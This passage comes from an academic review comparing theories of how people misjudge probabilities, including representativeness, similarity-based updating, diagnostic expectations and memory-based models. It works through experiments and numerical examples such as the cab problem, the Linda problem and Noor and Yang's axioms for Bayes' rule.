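|---|---|---|
| Chose the less common colour as the most common | 35% | 46% |
| Estimated lead of purple over the other colour (correct: 1 shirt) | 0.54 | −0.72 |

Bordalo and colleagues ran six experiments of this kind with more than 1,000 participants. All six results went in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant on their own. The size of the effect also does not fit the power formula. No boy wears green in the second condition, so the ratio for green is infinite, and the formula implies that people will remember every girl as wearing green.

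Zhao's similarity-based rule predicts the same shift. When the boys' shirts change from green to blue, the probability that someone in green is a girl rises from a half to 1, while the probability for someone in purple stays at a half. The rule therefore ranks green above purple for girls whenever α is below about 0.90. The experiment shows that contrast between groups matters, but not whether people judge by distinctiveness or by overlap.

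Bordalo and colleagues also analysed surveys of American liberals and conservatives. Respondents exaggerated the differences between the two sides, especially when a group's distinctive positions were far from its most common one. For instance, conservatives' average rating of the moral importance of caring for the weak was 4.21 on a six-point scale, but respondents guessed 3.15. This fits the model, although nobody varied the comparison group in these surveys.

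### Red hair among the Irish

About 10 per cent of Irish people have red hair, according to Bordalo and colleagues, yet red hair is part of the Irish stereotype. To compare the two theories, imagine a population of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are Irish. Ten of the Irish people have red hair, as do 99 of the other 9,900 people. Those 9,900 include 100 Scots, 10 of whom have red hair.

Compared with everyone else, the Irish are ten times as likely to have red hair. Compared with the Scots, they are equally likely to. The table uses θ = 1 for the stereotypes model and α = 0.5 for Zhao's rule:

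| Irish people with | True share | Believed share, compared with everyone else | Believed share, compared with Scots | Similarity S to "Irish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red hair | 10% | 55% | 10% | 0.096 |
| Other hair | 90% | 45% | 90% | 0.090 |

When the comparison is with everyone else, both theories make red hair seem more probable than other hair, although nine in ten Irish people do not have it. The agreement is no accident. Suppose the comparison group is the whole population, including the Irish. The ratio is then P(t|G)/P(t), which by Bayes' rule equals P(G|t)/P(G). Since P(G) is the same for every type, the believed share is proportional to

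P(t|G) × P(G|t)^θ

Zhao's weighted geometric mean of the same two conditionals ranks the types in the same order if θ = (1 − α)/α, which is 1 when α = 0.5. Distinctiveness and overlap in Zhao's sense then give the same ranking. The match is only approximate when the comparison group leaves out the Irish, but the difference is small because they are a small part of the population.

Bordalo and colleagues think that distinctive types come to mind first and that people do not adjust enough afterwards. They reject the explanation that people mechanically confuse P(t|G) with P(G|t). But if people compare a group with the whole population, how they rank types cannot show which explanation is right.

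The theories make different predictions when only the comparison group changes. Red hair does not distinguish the Irish from the Scots, so the stereotypes model predicts that people who compare the two will stop overestimating how common it is among the Irish. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that "Catholic" would then be a more plausible stereotype of the Irish, because religion separates the two groups more than hair color does. Zhao's rule predicts no change, because the numbers of red-haired Irish people, other Irish people and other red-haired people stay the same.

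A defender of Zhao's rule could reply that someone who compares the Irish with the Scots is considering only those 200 people. Half of the red-haired people among them are Irish, and so are half of those with other hair, so the rule would correctly rank other hair first. But Zhao's axioms take the population as given and do not explain why comparing two groups would shrink it.

A better experiment would show every participant the whole population and change only the comparison group. Participants could see girls, boys and adults in coloured shirts, answer a question comparing the girls with either the boys or the adults, and then judge the girls. A difference in judgements between the two conditions would favour distinctiveness.

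Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, came close to such a test. Their 241 participants estimated a number between 0 and 100 for each of 75 imaginary people, who came from either an orange group with an average of 60 or a green group with an average of 40. Participants learned a person's group and then saw that person's number as black dots for a quarter of a second. They guessed too high for orange people and too low for green people. Participants who dealt with only one group throughout did not show this bias.

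The similarity-based rule can explain why the bias vanished. If everyone is orange, membership of the orange group is not evidence, so there is nothing to confuse with its reverse. The rule cannot explain why, in another of Esponda and colleagues' results, the bias disappeared with experience when participants saw the dots three seconds before learning the group. The evidence was the same in both orders, and Zhao's theory does not account for order. Esponda and colleagues conclude that people who know the group perceive the dots themselves as more typical of it. Contrast here distorts how people read new evidence, whereas in the stereotypes model it distorts what they believe about the group.

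### From groups to news

Economists apply the stereotypes formula to forecasts by replacing the group with the latest news and the comparison group with what people would have expected without it. The believed probability of an outcome x is then proportional to

P(x|news) × [P(x|news) / P(x|no news)]^θ

This is the formula for diagnostic expectations. People give too much weight to outcomes that the news has made more probable, so they overreact. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve and the news shifts its centre without changing its width, the forecast moves 1 + θ times as far as it should. For example, if news should raise a growth forecast from 3 to 5 per cent and θ = 0.5, the forecast rises to 6.

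Kwon and Tang (2025), in *Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News*, used this model to predict that investors overreact more to categories of corporate news with more extreme outliers. They compared 24 categories, including product launches and mergers, and found that the differences in investors' reactions fit the prediction.

With two hypotheses, diagnostic expectations become a case of Grether's rule. The news changes the odds by the likelihood ratio, and the distortion multiplies them by the likelihood ratio again, raised to the power θ:

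posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^(1+θ) × prior odds

So c = 1 + θ and d = 1. Since choices between hypotheses reveal only the ratio d/c, this theory and Zhao's rule predict the same choices when α = 1/(1 + θ). In the cab problem, a person favours blue if θ is above about 0.25, or equivalently if α is below about 0.80.

Stated probabilities can distinguish the two theories. If blue and green cabs were equally common and a witness were right 80 per cent of the time, the correct probability that the cab was the colour the witness named would be 80 per cent. Zhao's rule gives that answer for every α, but diagnostic expectations with θ = 1 give 94 per cent. Most laboratory experiments with two hypotheses find c below 1, which contradicts both theories but is further from what diagnostic expectations predict.

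They also disagree about how people respond to evidence that supports what they already believe. Under a Grether-type rule that neglects base rates, people can become less sure that they are healthy after a negative test. Bordalo and colleagues point out that this cannot happen in their model, where people always update in the right direction but go too far. Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment is evidence against their model. The base rate of a heads bias was 90 per cent, but after seeing six heads in ten tosses, people were less confident than that that the coin was biased towards heads. Bordalo and colleagues reply that the experiment is not a fair test, because imagining the results of many coin tosses is much harder than recalling the types in a group.

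### When people overreact

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, combined distinctiveness with a second error that pulls the other way. Their model has two stages. People first pay too much attention to the states that are most representative of the signal, where a state might be the quality of an asset and the signal a rise in its price. This stage gives the likelihood an exponent of 1 + θ, as in diagnostic expectations. People then process the result imprecisely, which pulls their answer towards treating all N states as equally probable:

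final belief = λ × (belief after the first stage) + (1 − λ) × 1/N

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means less precise processing.

In one of their examples, an asset is either good, with a 70 per cent chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30 per cent chance. The two are equally likely beforehand. After the price rises, the correct probability that the asset is good is 70 per cent. With the illustrative values θ = 3 and λ = 0.4, the first stage gives 97 per cent and the second lowers it to 69 per cent, so the person underreacts slightly.

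Now suppose that the asset may be any of five equally probable types:

| Chance of a price rise | Correct belief after a rise | After the first stage | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 2% | 13% |
| 40% | 16% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| 60% | 24% | 28% | 23% |
| 70% | 28% | 52% | 33% |

The same person now overreacts. The expected chance of another rise should go from 50 to 54 per cent, but goes to almost 55. The person ends up assigning too much probability to both the best type and the worst type, which neither stage can produce alone.

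Ba and colleagues tested the model on 3,856 people recruited online. Participants knew how many red and blue balls each of several bags held and how probable each bag was. They saw one ball from a randomly chosen bag and gave the probability of every bag. The direction of the error depended on the problem:

| Feature of the problem | More overreaction | Less overreaction, or underreaction |
|---|---|---|
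| Number of equally probable bags | Three or more, increasing up to eleven | Two |
| Strength of the evidence | Weak | Strong |
| Bags with a high base rate | Those with middling mixtures | Those with extreme mixtures |
| Colour of the ball | Surprising, given the base rates | Expected |

Most people underreacted when there were two equally probable bags, but most overreacted when there were three. Some people moved their beliefs in the wrong direction, and this happened nearly three times as often when the ball had the expected colour as when it had the surprising one.

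Further experiments tested the role of attention. After seeing the ball, participants looked mostly at the most representative bag, and they overreacted more when the researchers limited their attention. When the researchers directed attention to a random bag in a version with five bags, participants gave that bag too much weight and underreacted on average.

Ba and colleagues also measured how much of the predictable variation in beliefs each model explained beyond Bayes' rule. Imprecise processing alone explained all of it in simple problems but only 36 per cent in complex ones, where both stages together explained 92 per cent.

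When all bags are equally probable beforehand, the most representative bag is also the most probable one after the draw. People who focus only on the most probable bag would therefore overreact too. Giving the middle bags high base rates helps separate these explanations, because a middle bag can then remain the most probable while an extreme one is the most representative. People overreacted more in those problems, which supports the view that representative means distinctive.

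Zhao's rule has trouble explaining the results of the experiments with equal base rates. If people divide 100 per cent among the bags in proportion to S, the rule gives the correct answer for any number of bags, so it predicts neither the underreaction seen with two bags nor the overreaction seen with three.

The number of bags may matter only when the bags differ. Ba and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment by Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards in which people underreacted with ten bags of only two kinds. They suggest that people group identical bags together, though they did not test this.

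Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, offer an explanation that does not rely on representativeness. In their model, people start from how strong evidence has usually been in their experience and adjust too little for the features of the current problem. Neglecting one feature makes them overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in Ba and colleagues' experiments. Neglecting several features can make them overreact to both.

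## Can memory and past cases explain judgements of similarity?

Zhao's rule and the stereotypes model both start from correct frequencies, which people seldom know. People do know of particular librarians and farmers they have met or heard about. Several theories therefore build beliefs from individual cases. In these theories, similarity is a relation between two cases, or between a case and a question.

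### Weighing past cases

Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, consider a physician who has to give the probabilities of several outcomes for a new patient. The overall frequencies among her past patients are a poor guide, because those patients differ from the new one in age, heart condition and much else. If she uses only patients who match on every measurement, she may have very few or none. The formula counts every past patient but gives the similar ones more weight:

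P(outcome) = total similarity of past cases with that outcome / total similarity of all past cases

If all past patients are equally similar to the new one, this gives the overall frequencies. If only exact matches have any weight, it gives the frequencies among exact matches. Here is an example with three past cases:

| Past patient | Outcome | Similarity to the new patient | Resulting probability of that outcome |
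|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full recovery | 3 | 3/6 = 50% |
| Second | Partial recovery | 2 | 2/6 = 33% |
| Third | No recovery | 1 | 1/6 = 17% |

Two axioms lie behind the formula. Invariance requires that the order of the cases make no difference. (If recent cases should count for more, the date has to be part of each case's description.) Concatenation concerns what happens when the physician pools two databases, D and E. Her new belief must lie strictly between the beliefs she would form from each:

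p(D and E pooled) = λp(D) + (1 − λ)p(E), for some λ between 0 and 1

In the example, the first two patients alone give probabilities of 60, 40 and 0 per cent, and the third alone gives 0, 0 and 100. The pooled belief puts a weight of 5/6 on the first set of probabilities, because the first two patients account for that share of the total similarity. For decisions, the axiom means that if each database alone would lead the physician to prefer one treatment to another, the pooled database must do so too.

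Billot and colleagues prove that a person's beliefs satisfy both axioms exactly when those beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs that each case would produce alone. The weights are unique except for a common factor. The average becomes the formula above if we also assume that an outcome that never occurred gets probability zero and that renaming the outcomes doesn't change their probabilities.

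The theorem needs at least three outcomes, and beliefs that do not all lie on one line. In the example, the belief based on the first two patients fixes the ratio of their weights at 3 to 2, and the belief based on the second and third fixes theirs at 2 to 1. The belief based on all three must then lie on the line from the first pair's belief to the third patient's, and also on the line from the second pair's belief to the first patient's. These lines cross at only one point, which determines the belief. With two outcomes, all beliefs lie on a single line, so knowing that the combined belief lies between two others does not determine it. Wang (2019), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies: A Comment*, strengthened the result to cover different cases that lead to the same belief, such as two patients who both recovered.

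In this theory, similarity determines how much each case counts as evidence, but the answer is still a frequency. Common outcomes therefore keep their advantage, and a part can never be more probable than the whole. It is not a theory of error. Take the district with 10 librarians and 200 farmers, and give people who fit the description a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.2. The probability of "librarian" is then 8.4/64.4, or 13 per cent. This is between the base rate of 5 per cent and the correct answer of 29 per cent, so the base rate has too much influence, whereas Kahneman and Tversky found that it has too little.

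Like judgement by resemblance, the formula ignores the amount of evidence. Pooling a database with an exact copy of itself leaves the belief unchanged. If the database contains only one patient, who recovered, the formula makes recovery certain, and adding a thousand such patients changes nothing. Billot and colleagues accept that this is unreasonable for very small databases and recommend the formula for larger ones. Bleile (2014), in *Essays on Case Based Belief Formation*, instead weakens the concatenation axiom, so that the estimate a person draws from one kind of case can change as more such cases accumulate. *Multiple Priors as Similarity Weighted Frequencies* extends the approach to people who hold a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one.

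Concatenation can also fail when people reason about an underlying cause. Suppose a person estimates a coin's bias from two databases, one containing only heads and the other only tails. From either database alone, the person would expect the next two tosses to match. The pooled data suggest a fair coin, which gives one head and one tail half the time, so the pooled belief does not lie between the other two.

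The axioms do not determine which cases are similar. Billot and colleagues regard this as an empirical question and recommend estimating the similarity weights from past data.

### Searching memory for examples

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2022), in *Memory and Probability*, use similarity to explain mistakes. In their model, a person compares two hypotheses by trying to recall examples of each. The chance that an experience comes to mind is proportional to its similarity to the hypothesis, and all the other experiences in memory compete with it. The person discards memories that do not fit the hypothesis and counts the successes. With many attempts, the answer approaches

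judged probability of H₁ = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the chances that an attempt to recall an example of each hypothesis succeeds.

Suppose someone remembers all 210 people in the district, and that similarity falls to a fifth for each difference in occupation or in whether the person fits the description. The table shows how strongly each group competes for recall:

| Group in memory | When thinking of librarians who fit | When thinking of farmers who fit |
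|---|---|---|
| 8 librarians who fit | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2 other librarians | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 farmers who fit | 4 | 20 |
| 180 other farmers | 7.2 | 36 |
| Chance of success | 8/19.6 = 41% | 20/57.7 = 35% |

The judged probability of "librarian" is 41/(41 + 35), or 54 per cent, so the person wrongly thinks the man is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer. This mistake comes mostly from the 180 other farmers, who interfere with recall of the 20 who fit. If the person remembered only the 28 people who fit, the judged probability would be 42 per cent. That is still too high, because thinking about a rare hypothesis makes its examples easier to recall than their numbers warrant.

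So the same similarity of one-fifth gives 13 per cent in the theory of Billot and colleagues and 54 per cent in the memory model. The physician counts dissimilar cases as weak evidence, whereas the person searching memory doesn't count them but recalls fewer of the relevant cases because of them. The two theories are still closely related. With two hypotheses and this measure of similarity, the memory model overestimates a hypothesis exactly when its similarity-weighted frequency is below a half.

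The model explains the Linda problem in the same way. Many bank tellers were never activists, and they interfere when people try to think of one who was. Few of these non-activists are feminists, so they interfere less when people try to think of a feminist bank teller who was an activist.

In a test of the model, 963 students saw 40 words one at a time and then estimated the chance that a word drawn at random from the list named an animal. They also listed the words they could remember.

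| Words on the list | Answers offered | Average error in the estimate | Animals among words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% animals, 80% people's names | Animal, anything else | +2.5 points | 40% |
| 40% animals, 60% people's names | Animal, anything else | +1.0 | 54% |
| 40% animals, 60% unrelated words | Animal, anything else | +12.7 | 66% |
| 40% animals, 60% people's names | Animal, man's name, woman's name | −1.1 | 50% |

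When the other words had nothing in common, thinking of "anything else" brought few of them to mind, and students' average estimate of the share of animals was almost 53 per cent. Splitting the names into two categories had a small effect in the other direction. Zhao's theory allows neither result, because the students were given no evidence in these questions and so there is no conditional to reverse. But the results concern how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman treated as a separate heuristic, availability, so they do not show that people judge by resemblance.

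A second experiment is closer to representativeness. Students saw 20 orange and 20 blue images, each a word or a number, and estimated the chance that an orange image was a word. They gave lower estimates when more of the blue images were words, although the blue images were irrelevant. Zhao's rule predicts this too, since blue words reduce the probability that a word is orange. However, if people state odds in proportion to S, the rule also predicts that they will give too high an estimate when 70 per cent of the orange images and none of the blue ones are words, and the students did not. In the memory model, two effects roughly cancel in this case. Blue numbers interfere with recall of orange numbers, but the search for examples favours the rarer answer, which is "number".

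### Orange and blue numbers

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of irrelevant memories. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Representativeness*, showed 790 people in university laboratories a series of 50 images. Everyone saw 10 orange numbers and 15 blue ones. For one group the other 25 images were grey shapes, and for the other group they were blue words. Participants then answered questions about the numbers:

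| | With grey shapes | With blue words |
|---|---|---|
| Said a random number was more likely to be orange | 31% | 52% |
| Median probability of orange (correct: 40%) | 43% | 50% |
| Recalled more orange numbers than blue ones | 26% | 42% |

The numbers were the same in both groups, so the blue words must have changed the answers. In an online version with 1,738 people, the researchers replaced some of the blue words with orange ones. The share who thought orange was more likely fell from 54 per cent when there were no orange words to 31 per cent when there were 22.

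In another version, only the question differed between groups. The orange numbers were in large type and the blue numbers in small type, while all the words were blue and large. "Orange" and "large" therefore described the same ten numbers. Yet 40 per cent of those asked about colour said that a number was more likely to be orange, while only 17 per cent of those asked about size said it was more likely to be large. Large words interfere with memories of large numbers, and blue words interfere with memories of blue numbers.

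Bordalo and colleagues reject the explanation that people reverse the conditional, because someone who relied on the reversed conditional alone would call orange more likely however few of the numbers were orange. This is a good objection to complete reversal, but Zhao's rule also gives the correct conditional some weight. With blue words, the rule favours orange if α is below about 0.71. With grey shapes, it favours blue for every α. It also predicts the direction of the other two results.

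The recall evidence is harder to explain with a rule about probabilities. Participants who saw blue words remembered about two fewer blue numbers, and 87 per cent of all participants named the colour they remembered more of. But they gave these counts after answering the probability questions, and some may have adjusted the counts to match their answers.

### Recognising that two things go together

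Kahana and colleagues explain the same results without assuming that people search for examples. They start from associative recognition, a memory task in which people study pairs of items and later judge whether two items were paired. In their view, people asked whether a number is likely to be orange judge how well "number" and "orange" go together.

In their model, each image enters memory with its own mental context. Thinking of "number" brings back the contexts of all the numbers, and thinking of "orange" brings back the contexts of everything orange. The judgement depends on how much these two sets of contexts overlap.

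Suppose the list is a blue 5, an orange 3 and the blue word CAT. "Number" brings back the first two contexts, "blue" the first and third, and "orange" only the second. The model represents each set of contexts as a vector of length 1 and measures the similarity of two sets by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. "Number" shares one context with each colour, so its similarity to "orange" is 1/√(2 × 1), or 0.71, and its similarity to "blue" is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5. A number from the list therefore seems more likely to be orange than blue, although there is one number of each colour.

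For a hypothesis h and data d in general, the similarity is the number of shared contexts divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. In terms of probabilities, this is

P(h and d) / √[P(h) × P(d)] = √[P(h|d) × P(d|h)]

The right-hand side is Zhao's rule with α = 0.5, which gives the reversed conditional the same weight as the correct one, even though nobody in the model confuses the two. The reversed conditional matters because each blue word adds a context for "blue" that "number" does not share.

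A Bayesian thinks h more likely than its rival h′ whenever P(h|d) exceeds P(h′|d). In this model, it is enough that

P(h|d) / P(h′|d) > √[P(h) / P(h′)]

With 25 blue words, blue images are four times as common as orange ones, so the right-hand side is a half. Orange therefore seems more likely if there are more than half as many orange numbers as blue ones, and there were two-thirds as many.

Since α is fixed, the only thing Kahana and colleagues estimate is how much random noise enters each person's judgement. They consider the resulting fit excellent. The table compares the share of people who said orange was more likely with the share that the formula and their estimate of the noise imply:

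| Other 25 images | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Grey shapes (laboratory) | 31% | 44% |
| Blue words (laboratory) | 52% | 58% |
| Blue words (online) | 54% | 58% |
| 19 blue words, 6 orange (online) | 47% | 49% |
| 15 blue words, 10 orange (online) | 46% | 44% |
| 3 blue words, 22 orange (online) | 31% | 31% |

The fit is good online but poor for the grey shapes, where many fewer people made the mistake than the model implies.

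To derive stated probabilities, Kahana and colleagues assume that people divide 100 per cent in proportion to similarity raised to some power. This gives Grether's rule with d equal to half of c. In Benjamin's averages, however, d was larger than c in most groups of experiments. Those experiments usually told people the base rates, whereas the model concerns frequencies learned from experience.

Kahana and colleagues accept that a number in the question can act as a cue. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues told medical professionals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result 5 per cent of the time, and asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease. The correct answer is about 2 per cent, but the most common answer was 95 per cent. That is the probability that a healthy person tests negative, not the probability the professionals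 were asked for or its reverse, the probability that a person with the disease tests positive.

The model differs from Zhao's rule on conjunctions. In the model, "feminist bank teller" brings back the contexts of feminists and bank tellers together, so Linda's resemblance to feminists makes the conjunction seem likely even to someone who has never come across a feminist bank teller like her. In Zhao's rule, a conjunction that never occurs with the evidence has a similarity of zero.

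### Can ratings of similarity predict beliefs?

Researchers know what participants have seen in the laboratory, but nobody knows how many people like Linda or Tom W. those participants have met, so a theorist could assume whatever memories fit the answers. Kahana and colleagues show that their model puts Tom W. in computer science if all 7 computer scientists in a person's memory resemble him and 10 of the 20 humanities students do. They concede that the same answer would be correct if none of the humanities students resembled him.

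In a 2026 draft of *Beliefs from Cues*, Conlon and Kwon warn that theories of what comes to mind can explain almost any behaviour after the fact if their assumptions are loose enough. Their remedy is to measure similarity by asking people to rate it.

Conlon and Kwon ran the experiment in March 2025 with 3,154 participants, who learned the rules of a dice game. A game has seven rolls, each of which adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 points to the score or takes away 5 or 6. Participants estimated how many games in 100 end with a score above zero (the correct figure is 46.2) and how many end with an even score. Some first watched an example game. The instructions explained that the examples were random and should not affect the estimates, and 95 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about this at the first attempt.

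| Example game | Average estimate of games ending above zero |
|---|---|
| Ended between 10 and 13 points above zero | 58.9% |
| None | 44.5% |
| Ended between 10 and 13 points below zero | 39.8% |
| Ended well above zero, with an impossible roll | 54.6% |
| Ended well below zero, with an impossible roll | 43.8% |

Participants also rated how similar various examples were to randomly generated games. Conlon and Kwon used the ratings to calculate each example's resonance and representativeness. An example's resonance is its average similarity to all possible games, and determines how strongly it affects what comes to mind. Its representativeness depends on whether the games most similar to it tend to end above zero.

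The ratings correctly predicted that high-scoring examples would raise the estimates, but almost any theory in which examples influence people would predict the same. Two other predictions are stronger tests. People did not rate even-scoring games as especially similar to one another, so an even example should not have made even scores seem more likely. In the main comparison it did not, as the estimates were 46.7 per cent after an even example and 45.9 after an odd one. However, a larger set of examples did show an effect of about three points. The most extreme examples, with scores of −42 and 28, were more representative than the others but resembled few possible games. As the model predicts, they had no more influence than moderate ones.

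Conlon and Kwon then fitted the model to average beliefs after 360 different examples. The model has three free parameters, which describe whatever else was on people's minds. Compared with predicting that people would give the correct answers, it achieved 77 per cent of the improvement that a flexible machine-learning method could achieve. When they shuffled the ratings among the examples, the model reduced the prediction error by only about 2 per cent, whereas a theory that could fit anything would still have done well.

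For this model and this game, that largely answers the complaint that similarity can be chosen after the fact. But participants rated similarity after stating their beliefs, so their estimates could have influenced their ratings. Any influence was probably small, since the ratings concerned pairs of games and depended largely on how close the final scores were.

The answer does not extend to Zhao's rule, because Conlon and Kwon measured the similarity between an example and possible outcomes, whereas Zhao's index concerns a hypothesis and the evidence for it. Zhao's rule also cannot explain why participants judged a score above zero to be less than 50% likely after a low-scoring example and more than 50% likely after a high-scoring one, since irrelevant evidence leaves rankings unchanged under that rule.

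Kahana and colleagues avoid the complaint in another way. They calculate similarity from the images that participants saw, so they can't choose it themselves, but this works only when researchers control what people remember. For Linda and Tom W., researchers would need to collect similarity ratings, ideally from people who had not yet judged any probabilities, and record a prediction before anyone else judged the probabilities.

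## How does the rule compare with other departures from Bayes' rule?

Memory models explain where a bias comes from. Theories can also be compared by which property of Bayes' rule each one lacks, whatever the psychology behind it. Noor and Yang characterise Bayes' rule with five axioms. Four are properties of this kind, and the fifth is a technical condition that signals can be strong enough to change decisions.

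### Four properties of Bayes' rule

Consistency under mixing of information sources applies when people do not know which of two sources they are hearing from. It requires that if they would choose the same bet for either source, they also choose it when they don't know the source.

Suppose a cab is equally likely to be blue, green or yellow, and a coin toss decides which of two witnesses reports its colour. Each witness says "blue" for 81 per cent of blue cabs. The first also says "blue" for 64 per cent of green cabs but never for yellow ones, and the second says it for 64 per cent of yellow cabs but never for green ones. If the report is "blue", a Bayesian puts the chance of a blue cab at 56 per cent, whether or not they know which witness spoke. Someone who follows Grether's rule with c = 0.5 puts it at 53 per cent if they know it was either particular witness, and at 44 per cent if they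 don't know which one spoke.

Noor and Yang show how a bookmaker could exploit this. The person starts with an even bet on blue and pays a small fee to swap it for a bet against blue. The bookmaker then names the witness, the person swaps back, and the bookmaker keeps the fee.

Independence of irrelevant details requires that a comparison of two hypotheses depend only on how likely each makes the signal that occurred. Suppose a quarter of cabs are blue, half are green and a quarter are yellow, and a witness says "blue" for 80 per cent of blue cabs and 20 per cent of green ones. After hearing "blue", a Bayesian thinks blue twice as probable as green, however often the witness mistakes yellow cabs for blue. Someone who averages the prior and the Bayesian posterior violates the requirement. This person puts blue ahead of green, by 46 per cent to 42, if the witness never calls yellow cabs blue,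 but puts green ahead, by 35 per cent to 32.5, if the witness does so for 80 per cent of them.

Homogeneity requires that only relative likelihoods matter. Noor and Yang justify it with the example of a coin toss. If people learn of a signal only when an unrelated coin lands heads, the signal becomes half as likely under every hypothesis, but its meaning does not change.

Consistency with the prior requires weak evidence to leave people's beliefs close to their prior. Adding the same amount to the likelihood of a signal under every hypothesis makes the signal less informative. If people would take a bet before hearing anything, and would also take it after the stronger signal, they must take it after the weaker one. Suppose 80 per cent of cabs are green, and a witness says "green" for 50 per cent of green cabs and 40 per cent of blue ones. A Bayesian who hears "green" raises the probability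 that the cab is green to 83 per cent. Adding 40 percentage points to both of the witness's figures, to make them 90 and 80 per cent, weakens the signal and lowers the answer to 82 per cent, closer to the base rate.

### Similarity as a flattened prior

Suppose a person applies the similarity-based rule, a weighted geometric mean of the correct and reversed conditionals, to each of several mutually exclusive states. If the person divides 100 per cent among them in proportion to S, the probability of state ω after signal s is

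P(s|ω) × p(ω)^α / [the sum of the same product over all states]

This is Bayes' rule with a prior proportional to p^α instead of p. When α is below 1, the new prior is flatter. If there are 25 drivers, 4 nurses and 1 glassblower, a person with α = 0.5 treats the ratio as 5 to 2 to 1. The glassblower's prior rises from 3 to 12.5 per cent, and the drivers' falls from 83 to 62.5 per cent.

Once the prior has been flattened, the updating is ordinary Bayesian updating, so the rule keeps the first three properties and can fail only consistency with the prior. It fails that requirement in the green-cab example. With α = 0.5, the prior odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, and the probability of green is 71 per cent after the stronger signal and 69 per cent after the weaker one. Someone offered a bet worth taking only if that probability is above 70 per cent would accept it before any evidence and after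 the stronger signal, but not after the weaker one. An uninformative signal would lower the probability from 80 to 67 per cent.

This failure is detectable only if people use the correct prior before they see evidence. If they also bet according to the flattened prior beforehand, an observer who infers their prior from those bets will find that they follow Bayes' rule exactly. Kahneman and Tversky's participants used the correct prior until they read a description.

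Flattening the prior cannot produce the conjunction fallacy if the person weights each group separately and adds the weights. In the invented figures for Linda, 100 of 1,000 bank tellers were feminists, and the description fitted 6 of those and 4 of the others. At α = 0.5, the weight of each group is its likelihood times the square root of its size, which gives 0.60 for feminist bank tellers and 0.13 for the rest. "Bank teller" then gets the sum, 0.73, which is more than either part. The person overestimates the share of feminists among the tellers who fit, at 82 per cent instead of 60, but does not commit the fallacy. It appears only when the person applies S directly to "bank teller" as a compound event, which gives a weight of 0.32, less than the 0.60 for feminist bank tellers.

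Adding up the states' weights also makes the answer depend on how finely the states are divided. Suppose the 900 other tellers came from nine towns, with 100 from each, and the description fitted the same small share of them in every town. If each town counts as a separate state, the nine weights add up to 0.40 instead of 0.13, and the feminists' share falls from 82 to 60 per cent. The lower figure happens to be correct, because all ten groups are now the same size and the rule has no differences in size to flatten. Zhao's ranking of events avoids this problem, since the similarity of an event does not depend on how its parts are listed, but it does not give additive probabilities.

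### Which rule gives up which property

Noor and Yang check several other rules. *Non-Bayesian updating* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2008) presents a rule that averages the prior and the Bayesian posterior. Whitmeyer's affine distortion is a straight-line transformation of the Bayesian posterior, such as an average with a fixed belief. *Divisible Updating* (Cripps, 2019) covers rules that lead to the same belief however a person groups the evidence. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2021) covers rules that allow only a limited set of beliefs.

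The last two rows of the table add the similarity-based rule in its flattened form and Noor and Yang's own model of limited trust.

| Rule | Mixing of sources | Irrelevant details | Homogeneity | Consistency with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Grether's rule | May fail | Kept | Kept | May fail |
| Average of prior and Bayesian posterior | Kept | May fail | Kept | Kept |
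| Affine distortion | Kept | May fail | Kept | May fail |
| Divisible rules, coarse rules | May fail | May fail | Kept | May fail |
| Similarity-based rule, single states | Kept | Kept | Kept | May fail |
| Limited trust | Kept | Kept | May fail | Kept |

Grether's rule can fail under mixing only when c differs from 1. The similarity-based rule has c = 1, so it is closer to Bayes' rule than most of its rivals. For example, a bookmaker could not conceal and then reveal the source to exploit someone who uses this rule.

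### Averages of the prior and the posterior

Epstein and colleagues explain their rule by temptation. People have a view of what the next observation would mean, and regard it as correct. Once they see the observation, they are tempted by another view. For example, they may feel after a run of bad signals that a good one "is due". Resisting is costly, so they act on a compromise:

new belief = (1 − κ) × Bayesian posterior + κ × tempting belief

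People underreact if the tempting belief is the prior and κ is positive. They overreact to the sample if the tempting belief is what someone would conclude from an uninformative prior. In the cab problem that conclusion is 80 per cent and the Bayesian answer is 41, so the compromise between them favours blue when κ is above about 0.22. People in this version neglect base rates much as they do under the similarity-based rule. But they also anticipate the temptation, so they would value the chance to commit to a decision before the evidence arrives, whereas someone who unknowingly confuses two conditional probabilities would have no reason to.

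*Conservative Updating* also derives an average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior, but from a different axiom that doesn't involve temptation. In its example, a person prefers coal to alternative energy but concedes that alternative energy would be better if the climate is changing. A Bayesian who learns of the scientific consensus that the climate is changing switches to alternative energy. A conservative person may stay with coal, because the news conflicts with the initial preference. But the axiom does not allow someone who preferred alternative energy from the start to switch to coal after hearing the same news.

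The weight on the prior may differ between signals, so representative signals can have more influence. But the new belief always lies between the prior and the Bayesian posterior, so representativeness in this theory cannot cause the errors that made the heuristic famous. In the cab problem, the new belief must lie between 15 and 41 per cent, so the person can never conclude that the cab was probably blue. Dick's description is uninformative, so the prior and the posterior both equal the base rate and the answer cannot move. A negative weight on the prior would allow overreaction, but could give some states a negative probability.

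### Evidence that arrives in stages

The order of the signals matters if people flatten their latest belief whenever they receive a new signal, as in the theory of Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin. Suppose the prior odds of a hypothesis are 1 to 4 and α = 0.5. One signal favours the hypothesis by 4 to 1 and another counts against it by the same factor.

| How the person uses the signals | Odds after the first | Final odds | Final probability |
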